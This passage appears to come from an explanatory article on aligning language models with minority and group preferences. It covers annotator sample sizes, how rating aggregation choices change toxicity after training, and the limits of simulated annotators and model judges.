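Recruiting members of the group deliberately is more efficient than recruiting at random. Suppose a new model lowers the share of outputs that satisfy the minority from 60% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual significance level, researchers need about 1,500 independent judgements from the minority for each model. If the minority is 20% of the population, researchers who recruit at random need about 7,600 judgements per model to get that many.

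### How annotators and technical choices change the model

Ali and colleagues also trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on their participants' ratings. They trained separate versions on different groups' ratings, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score the outputs. Training on liberals' ratings produced emotional awareness scores 5 points higher (out of 100) than training on conservatives' ratings. The difference between training on white participants' ratings and training on Black participants' ratings was also about 5 points. Training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores about 3.5 points lower than training on men's.

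The choice of annotators therefore changes the trained model, though not by much here. Technical choices had larger effects. The next table shows how much toxicity fell, on a scale from 0 to 1, with different ways of handling disagreement.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
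| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. It also left more data to train on, since there were about three ratings per reply, and only about 15% of replies had unanimous ratings. But the amount of data can't explain the whole difference, because averaging leaves one rating per reply, as majority voting does, and did almost as well as keeping all of them. This is probably because an average still reflects a dissenter's strong objection. A five-point scale likewise reduced toxicity 22% more than a choice between agreeing and disagreeing.

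Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods make models safer. Their experiment supports this for toxicity as GPT-4o-mini scores it, but it doesn't show that dissenting participants preferred the new outputs. Someone who dissented because they found a reply harmless may have liked the new outputs less.

The results on emotional awareness depend even more on the scorer. Black participants had rated the original replies as more emotionally aware than white participants had. GPT-4o-mini's lower scores for models trained on Black participants' ratings could mean that these models show less emotional awareness, or that GPT-4o-mini's standard for it is closer to that of the white participants. Asking Black participants to rate the new outputs would help distinguish these explanations.

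### Simulated annotators and model judges

Researchers who simulate annotators know every annotator's true group and preference, so they can check whether a method recovers them. They can also create cases that are hard to find among real people, such as two groups with exactly opposite tastes. If a method fails in these simulations, that is good evidence against it.

Success in a simulation is weaker evidence, because the simulation often shares the method's assumptions. EM-DPO assumes that people fall into a few distinct types, which is how the simulation generated them. In the country experiment, the simulator drew each answer from the national percentages for that question. A simulated Mexican user's views on the army therefore had no connection with their views on religion beyond nationality. Real people's opinions form patterns within a country, and those patterns might lead the algorithm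 to find groups that aren't countries.

Some experiments use language models to simulate annotators. Ali and colleagues cite a study in which 21 models showed much less variety in their preferences than 15,000 people in five countries. A simulated minority may therefore be a stereotype that lacks the real group's internal disagreements. Such experiments can't show how common a minority preference is or how strongly people hold it.

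Model judges are useful for comparing thousands of outputs, but two judges that learned mostly from majority opinion can agree with each other and still be unreliable about minorities. Wang and colleagues asked two models whether P-GRPO's text suited a user better than ordinary GRPO's. Both favoured P-GRPO overall, with win rates between 50% and 56% on music descriptions and between 67% and 75% on book reviews. On individual examples, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 and 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance.

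High agreement with people can hide the same problem. In Ali and colleagues' check, GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time. A judge could reach 85% by agreeing with everyone in the majority and with only a quarter of a 20% minority.

Before using a model judge on behalf of a group, a developer should compare its choices with those of group members, especially on pairs where they disagree with the majority. In the grant example, low-income students would compare some of the policy's answers themselves, and the developer would check how often the judge made the same choices. If the judge usually agreed with the students, the developer could use it to evaluate many more answers of the same kind. If it kept choosing the reply without the grant, its scores would measure how well the policy serves everyone else.
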